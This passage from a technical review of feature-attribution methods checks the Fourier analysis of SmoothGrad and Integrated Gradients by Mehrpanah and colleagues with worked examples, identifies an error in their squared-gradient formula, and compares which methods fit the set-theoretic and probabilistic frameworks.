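The gradient's factor depends only on the frequency in the pixel being explained, but SmoothGrad's damping depends on the frequencies in all pixels. Suppose the output is a wave in the total brightness of 10,000 pixels, with a frequency of only 0.1 in each. The squared frequencies add up to 100, so the noise damps the wave as much as it would damp a frequency of 10 in a single pixel. With σ = 0.1, about three billionths of the wave survives. SmoothGrad can therefore remove nearly all of a model's response even when the output changes slowly with each pixel, because it perturbs the pixels together. "High frequency" in the formula includes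 slow changes shared by thousands of pixels as well as rapid changes in one.

### Sign changes in Integrated Gradients

For Integrated Gradients, the copies cover a fraction σ of the line from the input to the baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave out the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Their Proposition 2 is that the sign of a score can depend on σ.

We can check this without any waves. Take f(x) = 3x − 2x², with input 1 and baseline 0. The output climbs from 0 at the baseline to a peak at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at the input. The average slope between 1 − σ and 1 is:

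(f(1) − f(1 − σ)) / σ = 2σ − 1

Very short paths give a score near −1, half the path gives 0, and the full path gives +1. Because the score changes continuously with σ, a feature whose score changes sign must score zero at some σ in between, even if the feature matters to the model.

In the paper's formula for this case (equation 5), the term that sets the position of the waves lacks a factor of σ(s − x), where s is the baseline, but the example shows that the proposition still holds. Mehrpanah and colleagues mark the pixels whose signs change with σ in heatmaps for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and find such pixels with both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In SmoothGrad, a sign can flip when noise removes a ripple that had outweighed the trend. If the ripple in the example above were negative, x2 would score −9.6 without noise and 3.0 with σ = 0.1.

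The paper correctly concludes that a negative gradient need not mean a negative contribution, but this doesn't make the sign arbitrary. In the example, raising x slightly from 1 lowers the output, which is what the short path measures. Raising x all the way from 0 to 1 increases the output, which is what the full path measures. The original Integrated Gradients always uses the full path, so this ambiguity arises only when someone shortens it.

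Integrated Gradients also handles fast waves differently from SmoothGrad. For one feature, the average slope over a stretch of length L is the change in output divided by L, so a wave of height A can add at most 2A/L to it, whatever its frequency. In Fourier terms, the gain is:

2 |sin(πωL)| / L

This rises until ω = 1/(2L) and then oscillates between 0 and 2/L. The transform of the path's distribution shrinks at high frequencies, as Theorem 1 requires, but only in proportion to 1/ω, while the gradient's factor grows in proportion to ω. Integrated Gradients therefore caps the amplification of fast waves without filtering them out, so "band-pass" doesn't quite describe it. The cap can still be enough, as in the model with the ripple, where the full path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of (3.5, 1.5), the same as without the ripple.

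### The case for squaring the gradient

Any function can be split around a given input into an odd part and an even part. When a feature moves up or down by the same distance, the odd part changes by opposite amounts and the even part changes by the same amount. The slopes of the even part cancel under symmetric noise, as they did for x² at 0, so SmoothGrad measures only the odd part. It also gives zero at the top of a wave, because the wave is even around that point.

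Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this a defect because an attribution should reflect a feature's total contribution. They also warn that averaging results from several noise levels can make positive and negative scores cancel out. Squared gradients avoid both problems.

This argument doesn't depend on the faulty formula, and it holds. Whether the cancellation is a defect is less clear. At the top of a wave, moving the feature either way lowers the output, so zero is correct if the attribution is meant to show which direction raises the output, but not if it is meant to show whether the feature matters.

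One can also answer the two questions separately. VarGrad, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines alongside SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies instead of the mean. Seo and colleagues write out how the two methods fit together:

mean squared gradient = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad

The squared score combines a typical slope with the variation around it. Reporting the two separately would keep the slope's sign and still reveal a feature at the top of a wave, where the slope is zero.

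Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model if one takes absolute values before averaging. Squaring before averaging has the same effect, so the filter that describes SmoothGrad doesn't necessarily apply to the squared version.

A smaller problem is that the authors justify negating scores by the minus sign in their formula for the mean gradient in terms of odd and even parts (equation 2). That sign comes from the notation and is no reason to reverse a ranking. The formula begins with −2π, but the Fourier transform of a rising sine wave also contains a minus sign. For sin(2πνx) at x = 0, the two cancel and the formula correctly gives a positive slope.

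### Testing the formula for squared gradients

For squared gradients, the paper gives this formula (equation 3):

E[(∇f)²] = 4π² ∫ ω² · |f̂(ω)|² · S(ω) dω

Here S(ω) is the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of √p, where p is the density of the perturbation distribution. For Gaussian noise, the factor that multiplies |f̂(ω)|² is proportional to ω² exp(−8π²σ²ω²) (equation 4). This is again a band-pass filter, so any wave's contribution should vanish as σ grows.

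A single sine wave is enough to test it. For f(x) = sin(2πνx) at x = 0, the squared slope of a noisy copy is:

(2πν cos(2πνε))² = 2π²ν² (1 + cos(4πνε))

The average of cos(4πνε) under Gaussian noise is exp(−8π²ν²σ²), so the exact answer is:

E[(f′(ε))²] = 2π²ν² (1 + exp(−8π²ν²σ²))

Without noise, the average squared slope is 4π²ν². As σ grows, it falls to half that value, 2π²ν², and levels off. This happens because squaring the slope gives a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency, and averaging over the noise removes only the wave.

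The table shows how much of each quantity is left for ν = 1, as a fraction of its value without noise. The last column uses the exponential from equation 4. (The equation also omits a factor proportional to σ, but this factor is the same for every frequency and doesn't stop the formula from vanishing.)

| σ | Mean gradient | Mean squared gradient, exact | Mean squared gradient, equation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
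| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Anyone can reproduce the exact column by drawing a few thousand Gaussian numbers ε and averaging cos²(2πε).

The error is in Appendix A.3 of the paper, between equations 33 and 34. The authors start correctly by writing the mean squared gradient as the integral of the square of a product:

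∫ (f′(t) · √p(t))² dt

They then replace this with the integral of g², where g is a function they defined earlier:

g(x) = ∫ f′(t) · √p(x − t) dt

But g is the convolution of √p and f′, not their product. The convolution slides √p along f′ and adds up the overlap at each position. Its Fourier transform is the product of the two transforms, which treats each frequency separately and gives equation 3 its simple form. The transform of a product is the convolution of the two transforms, which mixes frequencies. For example, when a slope contains waves of 20 and 21 cycles, its square also contains a slow wave of 1 cycle, which moderate noise barely affects.

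Another sign of a problem is that equation 3 gives a pixel the same score whether its value sits on a steep slope or at the top of a crest, because |f̂(ω)|² records how tall the waves are but not where their crests lie. The exact score does depend on position. At the top of a wave it is 2π²ν²(1 − exp(−8π²ν²σ²)), which is zero at σ = 0 and rises with σ. Similarly, the formula is the same wherever a distribution with all its probability at one point is placed. The paper calls this "counterintuitive" and attributes it to placing the origin at the input.

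### Which conclusions survive

All the results for the unsquared mean still hold, including the gain of 2πω exp(−2π²σ²ω²), its peak at 1/(2πσ), and the reversals it causes as σ changes. In their later paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues restate the band-pass result for the unsquared mean and refer to the earlier work for the squared result, which they do not correct.

The band-pass account of squared SmoothGrad does not survive. At high noise levels, the squared score of a wave with height A approaches 2π²ν²A², which keeps growing with frequency. In the model with the ripple, the squared scores at (1, 1) are:

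| Noise | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 242 |
| σ = 0.01 | 25 | 126 |
| σ = 0.1 | 25 | 88 |

Ordinary SmoothGrad ranks x1 first once σ exceeds 0.015, but the squared version ranks x2 first at every noise level because the ripple that the noise removes from the mean remains in the variance.

Proposition 1 of the paper is that squared SmoothGrad can give contradictory pixel rankings when σ changes. The proof uses two pixels that contribute equally to the prediction, each through a single wave of a different frequency, and applies equation 4 to show that their order reverses as σ grows. With the exact formula, the order never reverses for two waves of equal height at the same point in their cycles, because the score increases with frequency at every σ.

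The proposition itself is still true. For the model x1 + x2² at (0, 0), the squared scores are 1 and 4σ², so x1 ranks first when σ is below 0.5 and x2 ranks first above that. The ranking reverses here because wider noise reaches the steeper parts of x2², not because it filters out a band of frequencies.

The paper also uses equation 3 to derive a rule for choosing the best noise level. That rule has lost its theoretical basis, so the support for it, like the support for squaring, now comes partly from measured performance.

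### Why Theorem 1 does not reach masking methods

Theorem 1 is stated for "any perturbation kernel", but its proof uses the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, which states that the Fourier transform of an integrable function shrinks to zero at high frequencies. The perturbation distribution must therefore have a density, which means its probability is spread continuously over a range of values. Gaussian noise and the path of Integrated Gradients qualify. The plain gradient doesn't, because all its probability is at the input. Its transform has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so it doesn't damp any of them.

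The distributions for RISE and occlusion have no density in their basic form, because each pixel takes one of only two values. Suppose a pixel has brightness 1 and a mask keeps it or sets it to zero with equal chance. The transform of this distribution is:

E[exp(2πiωx̃)] = (1 + exp(2πiω)) / 2

Averaging over a mask that is 0 or 1 with equal probability multiplies a wave of frequency ω by a factor of size |cos πω|. This size is 0 at ω = 0.5 but returns to 1 at every whole number, however large. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles between 0 and 1 has the same height and slope at both ends, so averaging over the two values doesn't shrink it. If the mask keeps the pixel 95% of the time, which is closer to occlusion with a small patch, the size never falls below 0.9.

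Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge RISE's masks by interpolation, which also produces values between 0 and 1. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. An enlarged mask's value at a pixel depends on up to four neighbouring grid cells. If each cell is kept with probability 1/2, all four are kept one time in 16, giving a value of exactly 1, and all four are removed one time in 16, giving exactly 0. Even if the interpolation spread the remaining probability perfectly smoothly, the transform would keep returning to about 1/8.

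Theorem 2 doesn't apply directly to these methods either, because they compare outputs and never compute a gradient. Their heatmaps do look smooth, which Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute to the low resolution of the masks. That is plausible, but it concerns frequency across the image, not the frequency over a pixel's value that the theorems describe.

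## What have experiments built on the Fourier analysis found?

The Fourier account implies that a heatmap shows only some of a model's frequencies, and that the noise level determines which ones. In 2024, Mehrpanah and colleagues used this idea to design new ways of setting the noise level, and tested them by deleting and inserting pixels. In 2025, they measured how grainy heatmaps are and compared smoothing the explanation with smoothing the network. Many of the measured differences are large, but they support the theory less directly than the two papers suggest.

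### Choosing a noise level

Instead of SmoothGrad's usual 10% to 20% of the pixel range, Mehrpanah and colleagues look for the noise level whose frequency band best matches the model's own spectrum. They measure the match by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their heights. The spectrum of a large network is out of reach, so they rely on their formula for squared gradients, which equates the mean squared gradient with the overlap between the two curves. Dividing that overlap by the size of the noise band gives:

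similarity ∝ σ^(5/2) · E[(∇f)²]

In practice, one computes squared SmoothGrad at several noise levels σ, adds up the scores of all pixels, multiplies the sum by σ^(5/2), and picks the noise level with the largest result.

The formula for squared gradients is wrong, however, and this rule depends on it. For Gaussian noise on one pixel, the exact mean squared slope satisfies:

σ · E[(f′(x + ε))²] = (1/√(2π)) ∫ f′(x + t)² exp(−t²/(2σ²)) dt

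The exponential grows with σ at every t except 0, so the right-hand side never falls as σ increases. The paper's similarity is the right-hand side multiplied by σ^(3/2), so it always increases with σ. Within the one-pixel theory, the rule would therefore give the widest noise available for any model.

For one photograph in the paper, the rule gave σ = 0.5, halfway up the scale. Something outside the one-pixel theory must have produced that peak. The procedure perturbs all the pixels at once, and it blends the image with noise instead of adding noise to it, so the image fades as σ grows. Either difference could make the gradients shrink fast enough to create a peak. The peak therefore isn't evidence that two spectra match, though the chosen level may still work well.

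Researchers also have to decide where the scale ends. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the uncertainty in ResNet-50's class probabilities as they added noise. On ImageNet, the uncertainty rose and then unexpectedly fell, while on Food101, a dataset of food photographs, it rose and then levelled off. They set the top of the scale, σ = 1, just before the uncertainty stopped rising.

### Averaging over noise levels

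SpectralLens avoids choosing a single level. It computes squared SmoothGrad at noise levels drawn at random between 0 and 1, and averages the results:

a_i = E_σ[ E[(∂f(x̃)/∂x_i)²] ]

The paper recommends SpectralLens because squared SmoothGrad can rank pixels differently at different noise levels, while an average over all levels gives one ranking. But that ranking depends on the range of levels averaged, so the user has to choose a range instead of a single level. For the model x1 + x2² at (0, 0), with ordinary additive noise at level σ, squared SmoothGrad gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 4σ². Averaging over noise levels from 0 to 1 gives x2 a score of 1.33, which ranks it first, but averaging from 0 to 0.5 gives it 0.33, which ranks it second.

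A companion method, ArgLens, records the noise level at which each pixel's squared score is highest. Mehrpanah and colleagues read a low value as a sign that the score comes from high frequencies and is fragile. In two example photographs, ArgLens assigned a lower frequency to the features the network relied on, an animal's nose and an eye, than to the rest of the head. The researchers suggest that these features may be more stable for the network.

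The exact formula doesn't support that reading. If the output is a sine wave in one pixel, the squared score is highest with no noise when the pixel's value is at the steepest part of the wave, and highest at the maximum noise when it is at a crest. ArgLens therefore gives its lowest value in the first case and its highest in the second, whatever the wave's frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues themselves caution against comparing these values between images. For instance, a clear sky can look low-frequency at many noise levels, but that is little evidence about the background in a photograph of a car.

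### Scoring heatmaps by deletion and insertion

To compare methods, the 2024 paper uses two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the network's output as pixels are removed from the image, most important first, so a lower score is better. The insertion score is the area under the same kind of curve as pixels are added to an empty image in the same order, so a higher score is better. Barkan (2023) also deletes pixels starting with the least important, which should leave the accuracy largely intact if the explanation is good.

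The running model, f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2, illustrates both scores at (1, 1) when deleted features are set to zero. Deleting x1 first takes the output from 5 to 0, where it stays, for an area of 1.25. Deleting x2 first takes it from 5 to 2 to 0, for an area of 2.25. Inserting x1 first gives 2.25, and inserting x2 first gives 1.25. Ranking x1 first therefore does better on both scores. Like the deletion tests described earlier, both scores require a removal rule, even when they are used to test gradient methods.

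Mehrpanah and colleagues ran the tests on 10,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They explained the log-probability of each network's top class, whether or not it was correct. The gradient methods used about 256 altered copies per image on average, while RISE and occlusion used up to 8,000.

On ViT-B/16, squaring the gradients raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375, and the chosen noise level raised it further to 0.412. Squaring had a similar effect on Integrated Gradients, which went from 0.227 to 0.401. But RISE, which uses no gradients, also reached 0.412. The deletion scores, where lower is better, look different:

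| Method | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| RISE | 0.298 | 0.174 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.213 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.209 | 0.157 |
| Squared Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, chosen noise level | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| SpectralLens | 0.149 | 0.169 |

Integrated Gradients appears here without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline. The margins of error are around 0.01.

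SpectralLens has the best deletion score on ViT-B/16, but ordinary squared SmoothGrad does better on ResNet-50. The chosen noise level improves the score on ViT-B/16 but worsens it on ResNet-50, even compared with SmoothGrad without squaring. The paper describes the trends on the two networks as very similar, which isn't true of these deletion scores.

### What the scores can confirm

The comparison between squared and unsquared gradients is confounded because Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked pixels by the negated score for the unsquared methods. In the running model, SmoothGrad gives (5, 3), and negating these scores puts x2 first, with a deletion score of 2.25. The squared scores put x1 first and get a better deletion score of 1.25. Squaring therefore appears to help a great deal, but SmoothGrad's original scores also put x1 first.

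Squaring the gradients before averaging them stopped positive and negative slopes from cancelling, and it also removed the sign from the ranking. The published tables don't include a control that averages the gradients first and then ranks pixels by the square of the average. If that did as well as squaring first, the gain would come from ignoring the sign.

The same problem also affects the paper's finding that multiplying Integrated Gradients by the input makes heatmaps look better but perform worse. On ViT-B/16, the multiplication raised the deletion score from 0.210 to 0.239. The multiplied scores are meant to estimate each pixel's contribution. If they do, negating them ranks the pixels that most support the class last.

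Even a clear improvement in pixel tests would not confirm the formula for squared gradients. Under the correct formula, squared scores can also detect pixels whose slopes cancel when averaged, so good results for squaring are compatible with both formulas. Pixel tests compare rankings on real networks, whose true spectrum is unknown, so they can't overturn the earlier check with a single sine wave.

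Deleting pixels may also be an unreliable test in general. RISE ties for the highest of these insertion scores on ViT-B/16 but has the second-worst deletion score, so the two tests can disagree about the same ranking. One likely reason is that scattered deletions spoil the texture of the whole image, which can disrupt a network's prediction even if no single deleted pixel matters much.

In their 2025 paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues raise similar objections. Deletion produces images unlike the training data, retraining the network on such images takes a lot of computation, and the results depend on the replacement value and the order of removal. The 2024 paper had already acknowledged problems with the test. It presented the scores as a check on the theory rather than a ranking of methods, and noted that deleting patches instead of single pixels would act as another filter.

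### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

The 2025 paper replaces pixel deletion with two measures taken from the heatmap itself. The first, expected frequency, describes how fine-grained the heatmap is:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is a spatial frequency, the number of cycles across the image, and S(ω) is the share of the heatmap's power at that frequency. A heatmap with three quarters of its power at 2 cycles and one quarter at 10 has an expected frequency of 4. The researchers first replace each pixel's score with its rank, so that a few extreme scores can't dominate the result.

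The second measure, the explanation gap, is meant to capture how far a method departs from the original network. The paper treats every method as SmoothGrad was treated earlier, as an explanation of some surrogate f̃, and defines the gap as:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

This compares the two gradients pixel by pixel. Because the surrogate is often unknown, the experiments measure something simpler, the absolute difference between the heatmap's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient:

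ΔEF = |EF(∇f) − EF(e)|

where e is the heatmap. To justify the substitution, the paper models the network with a Laplace kernel, a simple function with a sharp peak, and argues that both quantities scale in the same way when the peak is very narrow or very wide. That is weak support for using one in place of the other on a real heatmap. For SmoothGrad the substitution isn't even necessary, since the surrogate's gradient is the heatmap and one can compare it with the plain gradient directly.

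### Smoothing the explanation or the network

The main experiment used small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One network used ReLU. Another used SoftPlus, which rounds off ReLU's sharp corner:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

A larger β makes the corner sharper, and in the limit SoftPlus becomes ReLU. The table from Mehrpanah and colleagues compares ReLU with SoftPlus at β = 0.9, using averages over 1,000 images. The measures have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter.

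| Method | EF, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | EF, SoftPlus | Gap, SoftPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's heatmaps less grainy but introduced a gap of 0.104. Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus lowered the expected frequency much further, to 0.202, and the plain gradient of that network has no gap.

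The paper's best evidence that sharp corners cause grain comes from varying β, which controls how sharp the corner is. On four image settings, with ten random starts each, the expected frequency rose on average as the corner became sharper. The number of layers made little difference, but batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, made the heatmaps much grainier.

For a fair comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each Imagenette network once it reached 60% validation accuracy. When they trained networks without this limit, for about 200 epochs, the smoother ones ended up less accurate, a loss the gap doesn't measure. Smoothing also requires training a new network, so it can't explain a ReLU network that is already in use.

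The effects were smaller on large pretrained networks. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency only from 0.263 to 0.247. Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.133, but a smooth result is expected because Grad-CAM computes a coarse map from a late layer and enlarges it. On ViT-B/16, the expected frequency for every method except Grad-CAM was within 0.003 of the value for the plain gradient.

One result went against the theory. When the researchers trained vision transformers from scratch on Imagenette, the version with ReLU had a lower expected frequency, 0.239, than the version with GELU, a smoother alternative, at 0.248. They suggest that transformers may not fit the Laplace kernel assumed in the proof. (In that table, the gaps for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation appear to have been swapped between the two networks.)

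### What a small gap means

The plain gradient always has a gap of zero because the gap is measured against it, so its zero for the SoftPlus network is not a finding about that network. A zero gap also doesn't make the gradient a good explanation for every purpose. In the one-feature model that levels off at 1, Integrated Gradients gives the correct total where the gradient gives zero, but any resulting change in grain would increase the gap for Integrated Gradients.

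Two heatmaps with a small gap can also disagree. A heatmap with all its power at 4 cycles has the same expected frequency as the earlier one with power at 2 and 10. Shifting a whole heatmap sideways, with wraparound at the edge, doesn't change its power spectrum, so the expected frequency doesn't depend on position. The paper counts this as an advantage, but it means that highlighting a dog and highlighting the grass beside it can give the same value. Reversing the ranking, so that the most important pixel becomes the least important, also leaves the expected frequency unchanged.

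This helps explain why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have gaps below 0.01 on the ReLU network, even though Integrated Gradients can reverse the gradient's ranking, as it does for the running model at (2, 1). The gap measures a change in grain, and only a large gap shows that a method has altered the explanation.

No independent group appears to have repeated either set of experiments. Other researchers have used frequencies to build new attribution methods. *Fourier Feature Attribution* (2025) scores frequency components instead of pixels, and *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* perturbs high and low image frequencies, scaling each separately. Both papers use insertion and deletion to evaluate their methods, and neither tests SpectralLens or the explanation gap.

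## Which methods does each view cover, and which does neither?

Covert and colleagues fit 26 methods into the removal framework. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive six from the probabilistic one: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE. The lists share only occlusion and RISE, so together the frameworks describe 30 methods. Neither group claims its list is complete. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose methods whose Fourier transforms are easy to analyse, and Covert and colleagues acknowledge that many other methods don't remove features.

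In the table, "stated" means that the answer appears in the framework's own paper, and "inferred" means that it follows from the paper's definitions. LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out) trains a new model without each feature in turn. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the dataset. NoiseGrad averages gradients over copies of the network with random noise added to their weights.

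| Family | Examples | Set-theoretic view | Probabilistic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the input | Occlusion, RISE | Yes, stated | Yes, stated |
| Shapley-based | SHAP, QII | Yes, stated | No, inferred |
| Local linear fit | LIME | Yes, stated | No, inferred |
| Subset selection | L2X, Extremal Perturbations | Yes, stated | No, inferred |
| Retraining | LOCO | Yes, stated | No, inferred |
| Loss over the dataset | SAGE, permutation tests | Yes, stated | No, inferred |
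| Gradient at or near the input | Plain gradient, Input×Gradient, SmoothGrad | No, inferred | Yes, stated |
| Gradient along a path | Integrated Gradients | No, inferred | Yes, stated |
| Gradient along many paths | Expected Gradients | No, inferred | Yes, inferred |
| Noise in the weights | NoiseGrad | No, inferred | No, stated |
| Calculations inside the network | Grad-CAM, LRP, DeepLIFT | No, inferred | No, stated |

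Occlusion and RISE fit both views because they run the model on copies of the input with some features set to their baseline values. One can describe each copy by the set of features it keeps, or as a draw from a probability distribution. The set-theoretic description gives the score exactly, except for the step that enlarges RISE's masks. The probabilistic description leaves an extra term and fails for features that already equal their baseline.

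Meaningful Perturbations blurs parts of an image. Mehrpanah and colleagues call it closely related to masking but don't derive it, because its hand-designed steps complicate the analysis. Expected Gradients is an easier case because the extra average it needs over baselines is much like the one over noise levels in SpectralLens.

### Why gradient methods fall outside the set-theoretic view

With a fixed baseline, a set function contains the model's output at only 2^d points. For the running model, f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2, these are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The gradient at (1, 1) depends on how the output changes very close to that point, which the four outputs do not constrain.

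To see this, add a ripple along the first feature:

f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2 + 0.1 sin(20πx1)

The ripple completes ten cycles between 0 and 1 and is zero at both ends, so every u(S) stays the same. But its slope at x1 = 1 is 0.1 × 20π, or about 6.3, which raises the first gradient score from 5 to 11.3.

| Method | Without the ripple | With the ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature (zeros) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
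| Shapley value (zeros) | (3.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.5) |
| Plain gradient | (5, 3) | (11.3, 3) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.01 | (5, 3) | (10.2, 3) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | (5, 3) | (5.0, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.5) |

The two models have the same set function u but different gradients, so no summary technique can calculate the gradient from u. SmoothGrad can't be calculated from u either, even though wide noise averages out this particular ripple.

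The ripple's slopes cancel along the path, so Integrated Gradients doesn't change. It still depends on more than the four outputs. The models x1x2 and x1²x2 both output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points, so they have the same set function, but Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for x1x2 and (2/3, 1/3) for x1²x2.

Removal rules that average over the data use more points, but they don't reveal the gradient either. If the values of x1 in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ripple averages to zero, so marginal averaging produces the same set function with or without it. Covert and colleagues describe gradient methods as using infinitesimal perturbations, and include none of them among the 26.

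### Why most removal methods fall outside the probabilistic view

Of the methods outside the probabilistic view as first stated, the Shapley value comes closest to fitting, and a looser definition of the explainer would admit it. Both the Shapley value and the probabilistic formula average differences between outputs, but the finite difference in the formula always compares an altered copy with the original input, whereas the Shapley value also compares altered copies with each other. In the running model, the score of 3.5 for x1 averages a difference of 5, between (1, 1) and (0, 1), and a difference of 2, between (1, 0) and (0, 0), neither of which is the original input.

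LIME calculates all its scores together. With equal weights and no penalty, its scores for the running model are (3.5, 1.5). If the user allows only one non-zero score, they become (3.5, 0), because x1 alone fits the outputs better than x2 alone. An average of slopes or differences in x2 cannot express this effect, since x2 scores zero because x1 has the one non-zero score allowed.

Methods that select a subset are further from averages of gradients, because choosing the best subset is not an average. Suppose a method keeps the single feature that gives the highest output. For the running model it keeps x1, which gives an output of 2, against 0 for x2. Adding 1.9x2 to the model doesn't change the choice, but adding 2.1x2 switches it to x2, even though the gradient scores of the two altered models differ by only 0.2. Averages of gradients also add up when models are added. Selections don't,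 because the method keeps x1 for the running model and x2 for the model 3x2, but only one feature for their sum.

LOCO fails to fit for another reason. It trains a new model without the feature being scored, and perturbing the original model's inputs can't show what a new model would learn. In the earlier example of two features that both copy a coin flip, a model that uses only x1 has the gradient (1, 0). LOCO gives both features zero, because a new model trained without x1 predicts just as well from x2.

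SAGE is a problem for the probabilistic view because it averages the predictions over the possible values of the removed features before calculating the loss. The probabilistic view would calculate the loss on each altered copy of the input and then average. Suppose the correct answer for the input (1, 1) is 3, and the replacement for x2 is 0 or 1 with equal chance, which gives predictions of 2 and 5. Averaging first gives a prediction of 3.5 and a squared error of 0.25. Calculating the squared errors first gives 1 and 4, which average 2.5.

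This difference also affects permutation tests. Covert and colleagues give them the same general formula as SAGE, which averages the model's outputs before computing the loss. But a common form of the test shuffles a column, runs the model once on each row and averages the errors, so it averages after computing the loss. In the example it would record 2.5, not 0.25. The removal framework therefore describes this form only approximately. The probabilistic view could describe it more directly if the loss replaced the model's output and the scores covered a whole dataset, but Mehrpanah and colleagues define their scores for one input at a time.

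### Methods that work inside the network

Mehrpanah and colleagues exclude methods that perturb the function instead of the input. Their examples include NoiseGrad, Grad-CAM, LRP, DeepLIFT and sharpness-aware minimisation, which is a method for training networks rather than explaining them. Of these, only NoiseGrad adds random noise. The label "function-space perturbation" fits the others loosely, because they use the network's internal layers in quite different ways.

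NoiseGrad is the method most closely related to SmoothGrad, and Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge a "duality" between noise in the function and noise in the input. However, the two kinds of noise can have the same effect at one input and different effects at another, as the ripple shows. The ripple can be written as 0.1 sin(wx1), where the weight w is 20π. At x1 = 1, adding noise to w with a standard deviation of 10% of its value reduces the ripple's average slope from 6.3 to almost zero, exactly as SmoothGrad does with σ = 0.1. At x1 = 0, the noisy weight is multiplied by zero, so the average slope stays at 6.3, whereas SmoothGrad still reduces it to almost zero.

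Grad-CAM works with a late convolutional layer, which describes the image through many channels, each a coarse grid of activations. Sarpong and Commey give its formula as:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

Here A_k is the grid of activations in channel k, and α_k is the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. Suppose there are two positions and two channels. The first channel has activations (3, 0) and an average gradient of 2, and the second has activations (1, 1) and an average gradient of −1. The left position scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The right position scores 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. Grad-CAM then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. It never alters the input or makes a prediction from part of it. For the same model and image, the heatmap can change with the choice of layer.

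Some variants of Grad-CAM do use removal. Ablation-CAM, for example, sets one channel at a time to zero and weights the channel by the relative drop in the output. If channels counted as features, this would be the same as scoring each feature by removing it alone. Whether a method counts as removing features therefore depends partly on which layer is treated as the input. However, the weights describe channels, and Ablation-CAM still has to combine them with the activations to make a heatmap.

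LRP starts with the output and passes it back layer by layer. In its basic form, each unit divides its share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit whose share is 2, they receive 3 and −1. The γ-rule, a variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, amplifies positive contributions. With γ = 1, which doubles them, the same inputs receive 2.4 and −0.4. The scores differ although the model and input are the same.

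DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the following pair:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the upper network and (2, −1) for the lower one. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with absent features set to zero each give (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. No formula that uses only a model's outputs and their slopes can reproduce DeepLIFT's scores for both networks.

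That argument excludes DeepLIFT from the probabilistic view, but it isn't enough to exclude it from the set-theoretic one, because some removal rules, such as TreeSHAP's, also depend on how a model is built. Suppose features x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and a dataset contains 40% (0, 0), 40% (1, 1), 10% (1, 0) and 10% (0, 1). Two decision trees can both compute 2x1 + 3x1x2, one splitting on x1 first and the other on x2 first. To remove x2 at (1, 1), TreeSHAP averages the outputs 5 and 2. It weights them 80% and 20% in the tree that splits on x1 first, which gives 4.4, and equally in the other tree, which gives 3.5.

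DeepLIFT and LRP are excluded because they have no subset function, meaning they never make a prediction from only some of the features, such as x1 alone. DeepLIFT runs the network on the whole input and the whole baseline, and LRP runs it only on the whole input. Sarpong and Commey similarly treat the rule for passing credit backward as a separate choice from the removal rule and the perturbation distribution.

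In the special case of a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside each unit), the most common version of LRP gives the same scores as Input×Gradient, so the probabilistic view covers it. Sarpong and Commey also report that DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients for small changes in the input. This holds only if the network consists of linear layers and nonlinear functions that never switch between increasing and decreasing, which excludes transformers and networks with skip connections.

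### The 2025 paper's surrogate models

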